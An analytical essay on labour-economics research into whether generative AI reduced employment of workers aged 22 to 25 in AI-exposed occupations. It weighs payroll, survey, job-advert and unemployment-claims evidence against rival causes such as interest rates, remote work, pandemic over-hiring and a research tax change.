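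The main sample follows the same firms throughout, so ADP's gains and losses of clients are not mistaken for hiring and firing. But this also limits the sample to firms that survived. Employment in the sample grew by 6.3 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, about twice the 3.1 percent growth in national payrolls. The sample also overrepresents large firms and AI-exposed occupations compared with the economy as a whole.

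Job titles are missing for about 30 percent of workers. Where possible, the study fills each gap with the same worker's most recent known occupation or, failing that, the next one. With these fills, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations was 12 percent lower in June 2026 than in November 2022. The decline was 8 percent with no fills and 7 percent with only the fills from earlier occupations. The fills affect the size of the decline but not its direction, so the study's conclusion that they do not drive its findings holds only for the direction.

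Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Dividing exposed employment, at 0.89 of its starting level, by less exposed employment, at 1.10, gives about 0.81, which is the headline shortfall of 19 percent. The same measure gave a shortfall of 15 percent in July 2025.

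Older workers show no comparable gap. The study also regresses each occupation's percentage change in employment on its exposure fifth, giving larger occupations more weight. The table shows the gap between the most and least exposed fifths in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Age | No controls | Controlling for college share |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 (3.6) | −9.1 (5.3) |
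| 26–30 | −4.8 (3.3) | −4.5 (5.1) |
| 31–34 | −1.4 (3.0) | −1.5 (5.1) |
| 35–40 | +0.1 (3.1) | +1.3 (4.8) |
| 41–49 | +3.1 (3.2) | 0.0 (4.0) |
| 50 and over | −0.9 (2.9) | −2.9 (3.4) |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat experienced workers as a placebo group. A slump in demand for what exposed occupations produce should also hurt 45-year-olds in those occupations, but they apparently weren't hurt. The comparison is less useful for ruling out causes that mainly affect people entering the labour market, such as a general hiring freeze.

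The gap arose because firms hired fewer young workers in exposed occupations. The rate at which these workers left their jobs fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed occupations. So if AI is responsible, it has mostly reduced hiring of young people rather than pushed them out of jobs they already had.

Two further patterns fit an AI explanation. The study uses records of conversations with Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to the model from those where they mostly work with it. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 points lower for each standard deviation increase in handing over whole tasks, and had no clear relation to working with the model. The gap also remains when the most obvious other sources are excluded. Dropping all computer occupations changes the estimate in the main sample only from −19.3 to −19.0 points, and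 dropping technology firms changes it to −16.6.

### Education as confounder or channel

Education is the only control in the study that substantially shrinks the estimate. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap for young workers shrinks by about half, from −0.179 to −0.091, and is significant only at the 10 percent level. In the main sample, which starts in 2021, the gap shrinks from −0.193 to −0.059 and is no longer significant.

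Which estimate is better depends on why graduate-heavy occupations did badly. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, or employers may have wanted fewer of them for reasons unrelated to AI. Education would then be a confounder, and the estimate of −0.091, which controls for the college share, would be better. But language models are good at the kind of written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach. If employers hire fewer graduates because a model can do what graduates learned, controlling for the college share would remove some of the effect of AI, and −0.179 would be better.

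The regression cannot show which of these accounts is right, so the paper presents the two estimates as the ends of a range. There are also almost no occupations with a high share of graduates and little exposure to AI to use as a comparison, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has a college share above 35 percent.

Occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees provide some separate evidence. Among them, young workers' employment still fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed, and the gap extends to workers up to age 30. Worse preparation among graduates cannot easily explain that. In occupations where more than 70 percent have degrees, however, young workers' employment fell overall and exposure made less difference.

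Controls for interest rates or remote work, taken separately, change the estimate much less.

### Comparing workers within the same firm

Some firms employ many young people in exposed jobs and may have cut back for reasons specific to those firms, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues also run an event study with a separate constant for every firm in every month. The constant absorbs anything that changes a firm's employment of young people by the same proportion in every job. The estimate therefore depends on whether exposed jobs shrank relative to other jobs at the same firm. If AI led a firm to hire proportionally fewer young people in every job, the constant would absorb that too.

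Brynjolfsson and colleagues led the 2025 versions of their study with this estimate. They reported a relative decline of 13 percent with data to July 2025, and 16 percent in the November 2025 version.

The same regression also changed the timing of the decline. In the raw series, the two groups begin to separate soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. With the firm-by-month constants, the decline becomes significant only in 2024, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen report in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a note published in February 2026. They conclude that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier fall. A decline that starts in 2024 could still be an AI effect, since firms need time to put a new tool to use, but the later start removes much of the coincidence that made ChatGPT look like the cause.

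The firm-by-month estimates then proved sensitive to changes in the data and sample rules. The first release, in August 2025, put the decline in the most exposed fifth at 11.7 log points (a log point is roughly one percent), with a p-value of 0.02. For the August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved the matching of ADP's job codes to exposure scores and filled in missing occupations. Under the original sample rules, the new data, which run almost a year longer, give a decline of 5.3 log points, with a p-value of 0.26. Looser rules that admit smaller firms give a statistically significant decline of 6.8 log points.

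The estimated decline for the second most exposed fifth held up better, at 10.5 log points in the first release and 12.8 now. The most exposed jobs lost less than this group, which is slightly awkward for an AI explanation because they should have lost more. Errors in the exposure scores may explain this. The finding that the decline starts in 2024 also predates the new data processing, so it deserves some of the same caution.

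### A smaller gap in the national survey

The gap is much smaller in the American Community Survey (ACS), a large annual household survey by the Census Bureau. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths was −2.2 points in the ACS (95 percent confidence interval −5.5 to +1.1), compared with −13.2 points in the ADP sample. Restricting the ACS to full-time employees, to match ADP, barely changes the estimate.

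Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace most of the discrepancy to particular industries. In professional services, information and finance, the two sources agree well, with gaps of −21.3 points in the ACS and −23.1 in ADP. In education, health and public administration, the gap is +24.5 points in the ACS and −7.4 in ADP, so exposed young workers did far better than the others in the ACS but worse in ADP. These last three industries employ 24 percent of young workers in the ACS but only 16 percent in the ADP sample.

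Part of the disagreement may come from the survey itself. The Census Bureau changed its population weights for 2024 to reflect a new method of estimating immigration, and it advises avoiding comparisons of totals across years where possible. Counting respondents without weights moves the ACS gap from −2.2 to −4.7 points, still far from −13.2. Young people who would once have joined the established firms in the ADP sample may also now work at firms outside it. The payroll data would then show a loss even though the jobs had only moved to other firms. The 19 percent figure is therefore an unreliable estimate of the size of the national effect, even if its direction is right.

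*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate. In the summer of 2026, recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. This does not settle the matter, because the payroll study measures a different outcome. A graduate who fails to get a software job and works in a shop instead is missing from that study's exposed group but is not unemployed.

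### The slide that began in 2020

The payroll study's estimates for the months before the release are far from flat. Brynjolfsson and colleagues plot the monthly gap between the most and least exposed fifths for workers aged 22 to 25. From its 2018–19 level, the gap rose by about 13 points in favour of exposed workers, peaking around mid-2020, probably because the pandemic did less harm to office work than to hands-on jobs. By November 2022 it was back near its 2018–19 level, and by June 2026 it was about 17 points below that level.

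Whether these data pass a pre-trend test depends on which leads the analyst includes. Relative to November 2022, the leads for 2018 and 2019 are close to zero, but those for mid-2020 are around +13.

How much of the fall after November 2022 an earlier trend could explain depends on whether that trend would have continued. In a rough calculation that is not in the study, the gap fell by about 13 points in the 29 months from June 2020 to November 2022, or about 0.45 points a month. At that rate, it would have fallen by about another 19 points in the 43 months to June 2026, slightly more than it did. If the gap would instead have stopped falling in November 2022, the earlier trend explains none of the later fall.

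| Assumed path without AI after November 2022 | Predicted change by June 2026 | Actual change | Left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap keeps falling at its average 2020–22 pace | −19 | −17 | +2 |
| The gap keeps falling at half that pace | −10 | −17 | −7 |
| The gap stays at its 2018–19 level | 0 | −17 | −17 |

The straight-line prediction of a 19-point fall doesn't depend much on the exact date of the peak. The plot shows the peak only "around" mid-2020, but moving it two months either way gives predictions between 18 and 21 points. The regression estimate of the fall since November 2022 is 17.9 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 11 to 25, so the predicted 19 is well within the interval. The prediction depends more on the assumption that the earlier decline was steady. If most of that decline came in 2020 and 2021 and the gap was levelling off by late 2022, the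 straight line predicts too large a fall.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not report a breakdown value, but their rounded figures give an upper bound. Under relative magnitudes, the limit depends on the largest monthly move before the release, which was at least 0.45 points, the average monthly move during the slide. Over 43 months, moves of that size add up to 19 points, more than the 17 that need explaining. The breakdown value is therefore at most 17 / 19, or about 0.9, and noise would lower it further. If the 13-point rise in 2020 took six months, or about 2.2 points a month, the breakdown value drops to about 0.2. By this standard, the result is much less robust than the French tax study's.

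Assuming that the trend changes smoothly also leaves it unclear whether the effect was a loss or a gain. If the slope can change by even 0.02 points each month, the effect could be anything from a loss of 17 points to a gain of more than 20. The slope changed much more sharply during the pandemic, so a realistic M, the limit on the monthly change, would widen the range further.

These calculations treat the pandemic as representative of how the gap might change in ordinary years, which seems too strict. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) extends Rambachan and Roth's method to let the analyst give different earlier periods different weights. Someone who thinks the lockdowns have little bearing on 2024 could give 2020 and 2021 a low weight and get a higher breakdown value. The weights need a justification from outside the data, and the result would depend largely on them.

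Averaging over many occupations can also mislead. *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) gives an example in which the relative magnitudes method makes an estimated effect of +6.7 look robust, because pooling groups that started treatment at different times hides how badly some of them were already diverging. After the analyst examines each group's earlier trend and drops the groups that had been through a bubble, the effect is close to zero. The most exposed fifth of occupations includes customer service representatives, accountants and software developers. Employment in these occupations probably changed in quite different ways during the pandemic, so it would be useful to check each one's earlier trend separately.

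### The case for a return to baseline

Brynjolfsson and colleagues favour the view that the pandemic boom had run its course by November 2022. If the gap was falling only because the boom was unwinding, it should have stopped at its pre-boom level. It reached that level in late 2022 and kept falling for more than three years, including the most recent year of data. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the August revision, they add that the losses are largest where people use AI to automate tasks and are specific to the young. A leftover pandemic trend would not obviously produce either pattern.

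This is a good argument against the straight line, because it is hard to see why a rebound from lockdown would continue past its starting point at the same speed until 2026. The straight line is more plausible if the slide was more than a rebound, for instance if employers began to need fewer junior office staff around 2021 for some lasting reason. Such a decline would be indistinguishable from the end of the boom in the figures for 2020 to 2022, because both move the gap in the same direction.

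The return to baseline depends on the assumption that the 2018–19 gap was normal. The extended sample contains only about two years before the pandemic, too few to establish what is normal. Even if the pandemic boom was over, factors other than AI could also have moved the gap afterwards. Brynjolfsson and colleagues interpret their evidence as favouring lasting changes that affect young workers over temporary or business-cycle ones, and name AI, disrupted schooling and remote work as candidates. They state that their work "does not estimate a causal impact of AI".

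Even flat leads would not have ruled out disrupted schooling as an explanation. Workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022 were roughly 19 to 23 when schools closed in the spring of 2020, so nearly all had finished high school. Those aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 were roughly 16 to 19 when schools closed. As younger cohorts replaced older ones, the share of the group with a disrupted high-school education grew each year while the gap widened. If employers in exposed occupations care more about that schooling than other employers do, there would be a growing shortfall among young workers and none among older ones, with little sign of it before ChatGPT's release.

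## Postings, hires and unemployment claims that turned in 2022, and the rival causes

Payroll records count people who have jobs. Other records count the vacancies firms advertise, the people they hire, or the people who claim unemployment benefits. Some of these other records show occupations exposed to AI weakening in the first half of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, while others show a break just after its release. Even a single fall in demand for workers shows up in each record at a different time.

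### From adverts to headcount

A firm that wants fewer people first stops advertising. Its hires fall a month or more later, once it has filled the vacancies it had already advertised. Employment falls last and most slowly, because each month's hires are small next to the number already employed:

employment this month = employment last month + hires − departures

Suppose an exposed group has 1,000 young workers. Each month 3 percent of them leave and firms hire 30 people to replace them. In April 2022 firms permanently cut their job postings by 20 percent, and from June they hire 24 people a month but lay nobody off.

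| | Adverts | Hires in the month | Employed at month's end | Hires as a share of employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 100 | 30 | 1,000 | 3.0% |
| April 2022 | 80 | 30 | 1,000 | 3.0% |
| June 2022 | 80 | 24 | 994 | 2.4% |
| November 2022 | 80 | 24 | 967 | 2.5% |
| November 2023 | 80 | 24 | 916 | 2.6% |
| November 2024 | 80 | 24 | 880 | 2.7% |
| June 2026 | 80 | 24 | 845 | 2.8% |

Adverts would show the decline starting in April 2022, while employment would show a fall of 3 percent by November 2022 and a further 13 percent by June 2026. Almost four-fifths of the job losses come after ChatGPT's release, although firms made their only cut seven months before it. With noisy data, a pre-trend test could easily miss the small early fall.

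However, a decline caused by a single old shock should slow down. In the example, the monthly pace over the last 11 months is half the pace between November 2022 and July 2025. The actual payroll shortfall reached 15 percent in July 2025 and 19 percent in June 2026, so its monthly pace fell by only about a quarter, though both figures are rounded. Real workers aged 22 to 25 also leave the group faster than the example's 3 percent a month, because about a quarter of them turn 26 every year and others quit. The effect of a single hiring cut in 2022 should therefore have levelled off even sooner. Such a cut could explain the payroll gap only if hiring in exposed jobs fell again later.

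Unemployment claims mostly track layoffs and other separations. The firms in the example lay nobody off, so they cause no new claims. Graduates looking for a first job usually cannot claim. But the number of people still claiming also rises when the unemployed take longer to find work, so a hiring slump can raise it without any layoffs.

### A hiring freeze and a narrow age band

The youngest age group also shrinks through birthdays. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. Firms hire nobody and lay nobody off for a year. If there are 100 workers at each age, the 22–25 group starts with 400. A year later, the 25-year-olds have turned 26 and no new 22-year-olds have arrived, so 300 remain, a fall of 25 percent. The 26–30 group loses its 30-year-olds but gains the former 25-year-olds, so it still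 has 500.

A general hiring freeze can look like the effect of a technology that replaces only young workers. This weakens the payroll study's comparison with older workers, because employees turning 26 would keep the 26–30 group full for the first four years of a freeze.

The arithmetic explains a gap between occupations only if hiring fell further in the exposed ones, or if those occupations rely more on hiring people in their early twenties. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that exposed occupations rely more on such hiring, since they more often require a degree and their workers start later. But they find that firms cut hiring below the level needed to maintain headcount only for young workers in exposed jobs. They also find a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, where exposed and less exposed jobs should rely more equally on new entrants.

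Comparing junior with senior recruitment avoids the problem, because ageing alone doesn't add anyone to the hiring figures, but the results conflict. Iscenko and Curto Millet find that junior and senior adverts in the most exposed occupations have fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, and that junior ones stabilised sooner. Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), also using Lightcast adverts, find in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* that junior vacancies for software developers fell by 14 to 15 percent relative to senior ones after ChatGPT's release. Both could be right, since the first study pools a fifth of all occupations and the second covers only software developers.

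Using records of actual hires, Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, find that by 2025 the junior share of new hires was roughly 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. A freeze that cut junior and senior hiring by the same proportion would have left this share unchanged.

The start date of that decline is less clear. Lambert and Schindler describe a break from late 2022. The economist David Deming, discussing the same chart in his newsletter post *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, dates the start to early 2022. Whether the decline began before ChatGPT depends on those few months, so judging the date by eye is not good enough.

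### Vacancies that peaked in spring 2022

Iscenko and Curto Millet both work at Google, where Curto Millet is chief economist. They analysed more than 238 million US job adverts from September 2019 to August 2025, using the same exposure scores as the payroll study. Adverts for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, then fell sharply for the rest of the year. They argue that this drop in hiring later reduced employment because firms stopped replacing people who left.

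They also argue that AI could not have reduced employment so quickly. In software engineering and customer service, almost half of the employment decline in the 2025 payroll study had happened by June 2023. OpenAI had only begun letting other companies build ChatGPT's model into their software that March, and it did not launch a business version with privacy guarantees until August. At the end of 2023, fewer than 10 percent of large firms told the Census Bureau that they planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months.

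This is good evidence that something changed before ChatGPT's release, but weaker evidence of how much of the later job loss that change explains, because Iscenko and Curto Millet compare charts and do not estimate the share. Their data start only six months before the pandemic, too short a time to establish a normal level of job adverts, so the fall from the 2022 peak could have been a return to normal.

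Adverts are also an imperfect guide to hiring. When workers are scarce, firms advertise jobs they cannot fill, and they can later withdraw those adverts without hiring fewer people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite work by Wiles and Horton suggesting that generative AI can lead employers to post more vacancies that they have less intention of filling. The timing does not fully rule out AI, since some employers may have cut back in 2022 because they expected it.

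### Claims that rose before the release

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) estimates each occupation's unemployment risk, the probability that someone in that occupation is claiming unemployment insurance. It combines employment figures with monthly state reports on claimants, which record the broad occupation each person last worked in.

Occupations more exposed to AI usually have an unemployment risk 20 to 80 percent lower than less exposed ones. The difference grew in 2020 and 2021, when many office workers could work from home. It shrank sharply from early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters of 2023 and 2024. Risk in the most exposed fifths of occupations began to rise before ChatGPT came out and then levelled off. It rose most in computer and mathematical occupations, with the same timing.

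California, Washington and Alaska are exceptions, because unemployment risk in computer and mathematical occupations rose there after the release. Frank and colleagues accept that timing alone cannot rule out AI as a cause in those states. California and Washington are important because so many software developers work there. The national series is an average across states, and its description suggests that each state gets equal weight, in which case California counts no more than Alaska. Unemployment risk in office and administrative occupations also rose nationally in the quarter after the release, but the rise disappears when Frank and colleagues leave out Connecticut.

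The early rise started from an unusually low point, and unemployment risk after the release was similar to its level before the pandemic. This looks more like a return to normal than an unusual loss of jobs. Unemployment claims leave out people who never got a first job, so the levelling off does not contradict the payroll study, in which firms mainly hired fewer young people and did not lay off more of them. Those left out could be having considerable difficulty. Unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR).

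Frank and colleagues used 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles to compare each graduating class's share of newly started jobs in the most exposed tenth of occupations with its share of all newly started jobs. If a class took 6 percent of the exposed jobs and 5 percent of all jobs, for instance, its score would be +20 percent. The classes of 2013 to 2020 followed almost the same path over their first two years. The classes of 2021 and 2022 fell below that path, starting months before ChatGPT's release. There was no similar shortfall in the least exposed jobs.

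Other results for the same graduates worsened later. Before ChatGPT's release, people whose first job was highly exposed found work faster than their classmates, but in the classes of 2023 and 2024 they took longer. Starting pay in more exposed jobs also fell after the release, relative to pay in less exposed jobs. Search times lengthened for graduates entering high-paid jobs too, so the change may reflect a weaker market for graduates generally. These figures exclude anyone with no recorded job within three years, and the salaries are estimates by the data supplier, Revelio Labs.

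### Hires that fell after the release

Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026) finds a decline in hiring that matches the timing of ChatGPT's release much more closely. Tucker, an economist at the US Census Bureau, used administrative records that link workers to employers, grouped by industry and state. In the industries most exposed to AI, hires of people aged 22 to 24 fell immediately after the release and stayed low. Over the next ten quarters, employment in this age group fell by 12 percent in those industries, after statistical adjustment, and was stable in less exposed ones.

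The hiring rate largely recovered by early 2025, but only because hires were divided by a smaller number of young employees. The same thing happens in the last column of the earlier table, where the rate rises from 2.4 to 2.8 percent although firms hire no more people than before.

Tucker also uses a triple difference, which compares young with older workers in the same industries:

(change for young workers − change for older workers, exposed industries) − (change for young workers − change for older workers, less exposed industries)

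Comparing younger and older workers in the same industry removes any shock that affects all ages equally, such as a bad year for banks. In employment data, it does not remove the effect of ageing: a hiring freeze shrinks the youngest group first, because workers age out of it and are not replaced. The results for hires are more convincing. Hiring of young people to replace departing staff fell abruptly around the release, compared with hiring of older workers.

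The triple difference also shows some earlier shifts in employment, hiring and separations around the start of the pandemic. Tucker suggests remote work and rising education levels in exposed occupations as possible explanations. The study is also limited because it measures exposure by industry. An exposed industry also employs cleaners and security guards, and a shock to the whole industry affects them too.

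An immediate fall does not fit well with AI adoption either, because few firms could have reorganised junior work in one quarter, as Iscenko and Curto Millet point out. Quarterly records also cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT's release from the effects of other events that winter, including the wave of layoffs at technology companies that began in late 2022. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared jobs within the same firm, they found no significant decline until 2024. The administrative data make a break around the release more credible, but its cause remains uncertain.

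### How another shock enters the estimate

A rival cause biases the estimate if exposed jobs are more sensitive to it. Suppose a shock changes employment by γₖ percentage points in quarter *k* for each unit of sensitivity S. If parallel trends would otherwise hold and nobody acts early, the event-study coefficient is

βₖ = τₖ + (γₖ − γ_baseline) × (average S, exposed − average S, comparison)

where τₖ is the true effect of the AI release. The bias is zero if both groups are equally sensitive, however large the shock. It is also zero in the leads if the shock has not begun, because γ is then zero in every quarter up to the baseline.

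A rival shock that starts at the release date leaves the pre-release estimates flat, so the analysis can pass every pre-trend test despite it. More data from earlier years will not reveal the shock, and a breakdown value does not help if the shock is much larger than past ones.

The formula also shows how large a rival shock would have to be. According to Iscenko and Curto Millet, about 38 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with under 2 percent in the least exposed fifth. If a shock reduced young people's employment in those industries by 20 percent and did not affect other industries, the gap would widen by 20 × (0.38 − 0.02) = 7.2 points. Producing the whole payroll gap of 17.9 points would require a reduction of about 50 percent.

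This calculation is rough because the shares cover workers of all ages, and the payroll sample has relatively more young people in those industries than the country does. But a shock to whole industries also doesn't explain why exposed young workers did worse than less exposed ones in the same industry. A rival cause has to affect particular occupations, or affect young people in those occupations more than everyone else.

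### Interest rates

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, just as adverts for exposed jobs peaked. Higher rates make borrowing and investment more expensive, and Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that the industries with the most exposed jobs are especially sensitive to rates. They add that adverts for exposed jobs also fell more than other adverts in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the cause.

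In payroll records from 2020, by contrast, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that hiring fell less in exposed jobs and separations fell more, so employment of exposed young workers rose relative to that of others. Both sources could be accurate, because firms can withdraw adverts without reducing hires by as much. But together they make it hard to treat exposed occupations as simply more vulnerable to every downturn.

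Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the interest-rate explanation using estimates by Zens, Böck and Zörner of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to monetary policy. Controlling for these estimates changed the payroll gap from −0.179 to −0.178. In the sample that starts in 2021, the gap narrowed from −0.193 to −0.174. The pattern also appeared both among occupations with above-median sensitivity and among those below the median.

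The control changes so little partly because, on this measure, exposed jobs tend to be less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is highly sensitive and has little AI exposure. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same research to support the opposite conclusion, because it found larger effects on workers whose tasks are easy to automate. But language models could not necessarily do the tasks that were easy to automate in 2020.

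The sensitivity measure has serious weaknesses. It is based on interest-rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects their effects on goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effects of the end of cheap funding for technology and professional firms in 2022. It also covers occupations in less detail than the AI scores and, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues noted in February 2026, does not distinguish young workers from older ones. If the measure is poor, controlling for it can leave most of the bias in place.

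Tucker reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. The study estimates how each industry responds to unexpected changes in monetary policy and finds that highly exposed industries are not especially sensitive on average. It attributes up to a quarter of the young workers' relative decline by mid-2025 to the unexpected changes through 2023, or about 3 points if applied to the 12 percent fall. That would make interest rates a real contributor, but they do not explain the sudden fall in hires.

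The payroll gap kept widening after interest rates had stabilised and begun to fall, which also counts against rates as the main cause. Some delay is normal because employment responds slowly to hiring, but a delayed response should have faded more than this one did.

### Remote work

The effects of remote work are harder to separate from those of AI because both affect nearly the same occupations. Lambert and Schindler measure remote-work exposure by the share of adverts in each occupation that offered at least one remote day a week in 2021 and 2022. This measure has a rank correlation of 0.77 with AI exposure. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both rankings, while electricians and janitors are near the bottom.

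Remote work could reduce junior hiring by making new staff harder to supervise and slower to learn. In Lambert and Schindler's model, a junior employee takes up some of a senior employee's time and may later become a senior employee. If supervision takes more time or learning takes longer, each junior hire is worth less to the firm. Field research supports the effect on learning. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais found that software engineers who sat near their colleagues received 18.3 percent more feedback.

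Lambert and Schindler study 243 million new hires from online career profiles and 407 million job adverts in four countries between 2017 and 2025. They first estimate separately how the junior share of hires changed with AI exposure and with remote-work exposure, then put both into the same regression. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated this with their payroll records and got almost the reverse result.

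| Change in junior share of hires per standard deviation of exposure, in percentage points | Estimated separately | Estimated together |
|---|---|---|
| Career profiles, 2023–25: AI | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Career profiles, 2023–25: remote work | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| Payroll records, 2025: AI | −1.06 | −1.52 |
| Payroll records, 2025: remote work | −0.32 | +0.59 |

The confounding formula reproduces the first two rows of the table. With both exposures in standard deviations, the separate AI estimate equals the joint AI estimate plus the joint remote-work estimate times the correlation between the two exposures. A correlation of about 0.66 gives −0.41 + 0.66 × (−1.42) ≈ −1.35, close to the table's −1.34. If both exposures are measured equally well, most of the apparent AI effect in these data therefore comes from the overlap between AI exposure and remote work.

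That condition is doubtful. The remote-work score records what employers offered, while the AI score estimates what a model could do. When two causes overlap, a regression tends to attribute the effect to the one that is measured better. Lambert and Schindler tested this by simulating a world in which only AI mattered and adding random noise to its score. Even when the noise was as large as the real variation, the regression wrongly favoured remote work in only 4.8 percent of runs. But errors in AI scores could instead be concentrated in particular kinds of office work, which the simulation does not cover.

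The result also held in many other checks. The estimated effect of remote work was larger than that of AI in 21 of 24 comparisons, which used three AI scores and two remote-work scores. It remained negative when Lambert and Schindler dropped each broad occupation group in turn. The main exception was new hires in the United Kingdom, where AI and remote work both had significant negative effects in one version of the analysis.

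Lambert and Schindler also compared firms that advertised remote jobs in 2021 or 2022 with firms that did not, after matching them on the AI and remote-work exposure of their jobs. The junior share of hires or adverts fell by 0.97 to 1.33 percentage points more at the firms that advertised remote jobs. This comparison is better evidence than an exposure score because it uses what firms did. But it does not isolate the effect of remote work, since firms that adopted remote work were also more likely to adopt generative AI later, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out. Lambert and Schindler had no equally broad measure of which firms used AI.

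In the payroll replication, the AI estimate for 2018 is −0.43 relative to 2019 and statistically significant, so the junior share was already moving differently in exposed occupations before the pandemic. With 2018 as the baseline, the separate AI estimate for 2025 would be about −0.63 instead of −1.06. The payroll version defines "junior" by age, while the career-profile version uses a seniority label that Revelio Labs infers from job titles and work histories.

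Remote work explains less about the number of young people employed than about the junior share of hires. Controlling for Lambert and Schindler's remote-work score reduces the payroll gap from −0.179 to −0.152. Controlling instead for a simpler classification of jobs that people can do from home gives −0.173. The gap also appears in occupations that people generally cannot do remotely, such as bank teller, receptionist and file clerk. Remote work cannot easily explain those losses, though few occupations combine high AI exposure with little scope for remote work.

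The two causes may also work together. Deming argues in Forked Lightning that the pandemic split junior work into tasks that people could do remotely, which then made those tasks easier to hand to AI. If so, some of the effect that a regression attributes to remote work would not have occurred without AI, and adding a control would not correctly divide the effect between the two causes. Lambert and Schindler say their results do not rule out large effects of generative AI.

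### Pandemic over-hiring

Many technology firms hired quickly during the pandemic and then cut back. This fits the peak in job adverts and the rise in unemployment claims among computer workers in early 2022. It fits the payroll study less well, because the gap remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology firms, and separation rates among young exposed workers fell after 2022. But firms with too many employees can shrink by not replacing people who leave, so falling separations do not rule out this explanation.

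If exposed occupations still had too many workers from the hiring boom, they would have had less room for new recruits. The surplus should also have enlarged the 26–30 age group, since a 22-year-old hired in 2021 was about 27 by June 2026. But employment in that group grew about 5 points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. There is no sign of a large surplus, although many people hired in 2021 may have changed jobs since.

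Employment of the most exposed young workers fell by 21 percent in the West and 13 percent in the Northeast, compared with 9 percent in the Midwest and 7 percent in the South. When states are compared by Claude use relative to their workforce, employment fell most, by about 19 percent, in the states with the heaviest use. AI could produce this pattern, but so could a technology slump, because states with many technology firms are likely to be early users of AI.

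### The tax change on research spending

Another shock was a US tax change that took effect in 2022. Firms could no longer deduct the full cost of research, including software development, in the year they paid for it. A firm that employed developers could therefore owe more tax that year even if its total costs and revenue were unchanged. This gave firms short of cash a reason to hire fewer developers, and the timing fits the early fall in software job adverts.

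The tax change cannot account for much of the payroll gap across all exposed occupations, which shrinks little when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations or technology firms. The rule also gave firms no obvious reason to spare experienced developers, whose higher salaries added more to the tax bill. But it may still have affected software jobs, or research staff outside the technology industry. The tax change is therefore a much more serious rival to ChatGPT as an explanation for job losses among young software developers than for the broader payroll gap.

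## When employers act before a release

Employers may cut hiring for exposed jobs before an AI release because they expect the release or already have the technology. The resulting fall in jobs is part of the harm, unlike a fall caused by interest rates, remote work or another outside factor. A researcher who removes this early fall as a pre-trend will underestimate the release's effect.

### Why losses can come first

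Hiring is a bet on what a firm will need later. Suppose a trainee costs a firm $15,000 more than they produce in the first year, then produces $6,000 more than they cost in each of the next four. Over five years the firm gains $9,000. If AI takes over the job after the second year, the firm loses the last three years' gains, or $18,000. A firm that gives this a probability of p therefore expects to gain

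9,000 − 18,000 × p

and stops hiring trainees once p is above one half. It stops two years before AI can do the job, and it stops even if AI never gets that far. An experienced recruit who covers their own cost from the first month is still worth hiring for two years. Early cuts of this kind would fall mainly on junior staff, which is also the pattern in the payroll study.

Some firms act early because they get the technology early. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it named several companies, including Morgan Stanley and Duolingo, that had already been building products with the model. If those companies had already cut jobs because of GPT-4, that effect would have come before the release date.

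Other firms may already use an older AI product that does some of the same work. Jobs lost to the older product are evidence that generative AI caused job losses, but they count against attributing those losses to the new release.

Malani and Reif (2015), in *Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation*, consider anticipation a reasonable explanation for pre-trends when people look ahead, have information about what is coming and gain by acting before it arrives. Employers usually look ahead and often gain by acting early. Whether they had the information is harder to establish and varies a lot between AI releases.

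### Ashenfelter's dip

While evaluating American job training programmes in the 1970s, the economist Orley Ashenfelter found that trainees' earnings had dropped sharply just before they enrolled. The estimated benefit of training therefore depended on which year counted as "before". Suppose a trainee usually earns $20,000, but earns $14,000 in the year before the course and $19,000 in the year after it, while other workers' pay stays the same. Training would appear to have raised earnings by $5,000 if the comparison is with the year before the course, but to have lowered them by $1,000 if it is with the year before that.

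Economists now call this Ashenfelter's dip, after his 1978 paper. They usually attribute it to selection. People sign up for training after a bad year, and many would have recovered anyway. *The Pre-Program Earnings Dip and the Determinants of Participation* used a large social experiment to estimate what trainees would have earned without the programme. Before-and-after comparisons and difference-in-differences both failed when checked against that estimate.

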